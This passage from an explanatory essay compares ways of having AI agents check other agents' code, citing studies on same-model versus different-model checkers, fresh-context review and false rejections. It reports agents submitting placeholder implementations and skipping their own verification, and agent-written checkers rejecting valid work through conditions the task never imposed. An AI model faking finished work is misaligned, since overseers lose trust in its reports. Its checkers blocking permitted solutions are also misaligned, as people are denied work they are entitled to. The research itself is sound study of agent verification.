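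The second hypothesis was that changing the checker's model would affect the results, for better or worse. GPT-5.5 detected 13 faults less often than the same-model checker and none more often (p = 0.0005). This compares only one pair of models, so it can't separate the effect of using another company's model from that of using a less capable one. GPT-5.5's checks also used just over half as many tokens.

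Every program the code writer produced was correct, so passing the visible tests never overstated a program's quality, and the checkers had no wrong programs to stop. The study shows that the checkers' tests would catch more faults introduced later, but it can't show what share of an agent's own mistakes they would catch.

In Sion and April's study, the checker that worked from both the specification and the code did slightly better than the one that had only the specification. The programs were correct, so the checker could copy their behaviour without copying a mistake. Konstantinou and colleagues gave their models faulty code, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

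Some of the improvement may come from extra work rather than independence. The two-phase checker had a large additional budget and up to six surviving mutants to write tests for, and the code writer had neither. A fairer comparison would give the code writer the same mutants and another 126,000 tokens to strengthen its tests.

*More with Less* (2026) provides some evidence about faults that were not planted deliberately. In this study, AI agents translated scientific programs into other forms of parallel code, and their workflow compiled each translation, ran it and checked its output. In a separate check of 999 outputs, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 117 (11.7%) as wrongly accepted by the workflow. These included 31 placeholder implementations and 25 that skipped their own verification. Since the verdicts come from a model, some of the 117 may be false rejections.

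### When the checker rejects correct code

Sion and April's two-phase, same-model checker would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. The main cause was a defect in the harness, the software that ran the tests. Many of the checker's tests were parametrized, which means one test function runs several times with different inputs. The harness called these functions without inputs, so they crashed on every program, including the reference. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid.

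In one run, the code writer correctly replied that the failures came from how the harness called the tests, and it left its program unchanged. Code writers received many invalid counterexamples, but none led a code writer to break a correct program.

With the harness corrected, the checker would have blocked 8 of the 15 programs. Excluding the remaining tests that failed on the reference program reduces that number to 2. For both programs, a test required the service to accept passwords containing characters that can't be encoded, but the specification doesn't settle whether it should.

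The figure of 2 is too optimistic for a team building something new, because the team has no correct reference program to identify the bad tests. For that team, the figure is closer to 8 in 15, at least until somebody investigates the failures. The code writer's own tests blocked nothing, which was to be expected because the code writer had worked on the program and tests until they agreed.

A low error rate per test can still block many programs. Only 0.7% of the two-phase checker's tests had a wrong expectation. But if each test in a 100-test suite has an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is $1 - 0.993^{100}$, or about 50%. A rule that every test must pass therefore gets stricter as the suite grows, even if the tests don't get better.

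False rejections were far more common in a larger study from October 2026. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write checkers for 222 tasks, such as fixing a bug or cancelling a customer's booking. Each checker was a program meant to accept any valid solution and reject any invalid one, written from the same instructions as an agent doing the task would get. Yin and colleagues then ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden cases, including unusual but valid solutions.

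The 19 models' checkers rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best balance, rejecting 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepting 67.4% of valid ones. If a team used a checker with those rates and 80% of its incoming changes were correct, about 98% of the accepted changes would be correct, but so would about 58% of the rejected ones.

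Most of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. One agent wrote a list of permitted operations for a banking task and left out a harmless query that the task allowed, so its checker rejected all nine valid solutions. Other agents' checkers rejected edits to source files that a correct fix could change. The agents had tested their checkers, but some tried only solutions that met their checkers' unnecessary conditions, and others never got a valid solution to pass.

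Sion and April's checkers had precise specifications and a fixed interface, which may explain why they made fewer mistakes of this kind. Many of the faulty checkers in *VerifierBench* evaluated both the result and how the agent reached it, such as which tools it used.

The simplest safeguard against false rejections is to run the checker on something known to be valid. For a refactoring or port, this can be the old program. For a new task, the agent writing the checker can first work through one solution itself. In a *VerifierBench* task about exchanging a product, one agent carried out the exchange to find the correct final state, and its checker accepted all nine valid solutions, while a checker written without this step accepted none. Yin and colleagues also recommend trying variations that the task permits, though they haven't tested how well this works.

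*SpecGuard* (2026) looks for bad tests before the coding agent starts. One agent turns the task description into an executable specification without seeing the tests. A second translates the tests into the same formal language, with instructions not to correct them. A third connects the two, and a proof checker establishes whether the specification fails any of the tests. If it fails one, every program that follows the specification must fail that test too. The method doesn't show whether the test or the specification is wrong, because the first agent may have misread the description, but it gives a person a specific disagreement to resolve.

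Telling a checker to be more thorough can make it reject more correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judge correct code as failing its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this more common. Sion and April address this by showing the person at release which tests the code writer disputes and why, instead of only a verdict. At the shop, the owner could settle most of these disputes by saying what the customer should pay.

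### Why a fresh context can help

If a model misses different cases on different attempts, a second attempt by the same model helps. Suppose the shop's model includes a test for an order of exactly 50 in half of its suites. With a second, independent attempt, the chance that at least one suite includes the test rises to 75%.

A model may also treat its own work differently from someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites a study by Tsui in which 14 models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they appeared as someone else's. This happened with 64.5% of errors on average. The models were open and did not use extended reasoning, so the figure may not apply to current agents. A fresh context is also usually shorter, so it has less irrelevant material to distract the checker.

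Song tested the idea by planting 150 errors across 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts, then asking Claude Opus 4.6 to find them. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, while a second review in the original session scored 21.7%, a statistically significant difference. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and its difference from the fresh-session score could easily be chance. Song initially reported a significant advantage over the single review too, but withdrew that conclusion after excluding a run with unverifiable records.

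Opening a new session therefore seems to do little by itself, and the checker's task may matter more. Song's reviewers looked for errors in finished work without seeing the original request. Sion and April's specification-first checkers used the requirements to decide what to test and what results to expect, before seeing anything the code writer had produced.

A checker that starts from the specification can also find gaps in it. Sion and April's checkers raised at least one open question in 91% of the runs with a specification-first phase. The documents service contained five deliberate ambiguities, such as whether an empty payment key is valid. The same-model checkers with a specification-first phase raised that question in 8 of 10 runs, while the code writer never did.

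### When a different model should matter

A fresh context can't correct a mistake that a model makes every time, such as always reading "50 or more" as "more than 50". A different model that reads the phrase correctly would catch it, but may be worse at other parts of the job.

Suppose 10% of the shop's faults are misreadings and the rest are omissions. A same-model checker that catches none of the misreadings and 80% of the omissions detects 72% of all faults. A different model that catches 70% of the misreadings but 60% of the omissions detects 61%. If half of the faults are misreadings, the same-model checker detects 40% and the different model detects 65%. In Sion and April's experiment, the code writer produced no misreadings, so a different model had little chance to show an advantage.

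In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models from two other companies looked for the same 150 errors. The best of them, GPT-5.4, scored 32.3%, not significantly above the 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session. On code alone, Claude scored higher, at 40.7% to 37.2%. However, the two models found partly different errors. Together, one review by each found 85 of the 150, compared with 64 for two reviews by Claude.

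That gain can't all be credited to diversity. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, but the difference was not significant. Depending on which of Song's repeated runs make up the pairs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%.

Xiang and colleagues' results also suggest that model capability matters. GPT-5.5's drafts improved from 71.6% correct to 84.5% when the same model reviewed them and to 89.7% when Claude did. But Claude writing alone reached 91.4%, at about half the cost of the pair. For these problems, a team with access to both models would have done at least as well by having Claude write the code.

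The case for using different models to write and check code is strongest for unusual inputs. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, programs from the same model shared more failures than programs from different models, and this difference was about twice as large on boundary cases as on ordinary inputs. Part of that increase came from the larger number of boundary tests. Failures also overlapped much less for some pairs of models than for others, so a team could compare candidate checkers on its own past faults before choosing one.

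Changing the agent system may not change the mistakes much. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs that had each failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent system and 55% of pairs from different systems. A few of the faults came from the specification being ambiguous about how to measure an angle, and a person would have to resolve that ambiguity.

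A mechanical proof checker differs from a language model far more than another language model does. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents write security software in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for proofs, and a prover checks that the code meets its formal specification on all inputs. Nothing the agent says in explanation can make the prover accept an invalid proof. But the agent writes annotations in the code, and if these included the specification, a weak one would be easy to satisfy. The system therefore also compares results with published test values and runs the software against independent implementations such as OpenSSL.

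### When executable tests have to wait

Writing tests before the code requires a known interface, such as the name of the shipping function and its inputs. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents build 108 browser games from written specifications, starting from an empty folder and using any technology they chose, so there was no interface known in advance.

One solution is to write the acceptance criteria first and the test code later. Once the rest of a game's specification was final, and before any game existed, a separate agent wrote the acceptance criteria in plain language. For one game, a criterion was that attacking the enemy base while its turret still stands must not change the base's health. Another agent divided each criterion into smaller items and froze them before anyone saw a game.

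After each game was finished, test writers read its code and worked out how to check the frozen items. For example, if an attack should land after a short delay, one game might store the delay as a number, while another might require the tester to measure the time between two events. Expected values had to come from the specification, never from the game. A reviewing agent audited the tests and could correct them, but it could not change the game or the criteria.

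This gives the checker less protection than Sion and April's first phase, because the people or agents writing the test code have already seen the program. A tester might unintentionally choose a check that suits the code. The code writers also knew the criteria, though not the tests. But the arrangement avoids rejecting a game just because its code has an unexpected structure. A criterion didn't count as failed if an error in the tests or their environment kept the testers from evaluating it. This also prevents some false rejections, but it could hide faults in games that are hard to test.

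The best of the four agent configurations, which used GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 64.7 out of 100 on these tests. No agent wrote acceptance criteria for its own game, so the study doesn't measure how much having a separate author helped. It does show that even independent criteria can leave out a lot. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 had similar functional scores, 59.4 and 59.8, but in blind comparisons by people, Astra's games had an estimated win rate of 69% against an average opponent, compared with 26% for Kimi K3's. The functional criteria cover rules and game states and deliberately exclude how a game looks, so the person who approves them would have to notice that omission and arrange for people to play the games.
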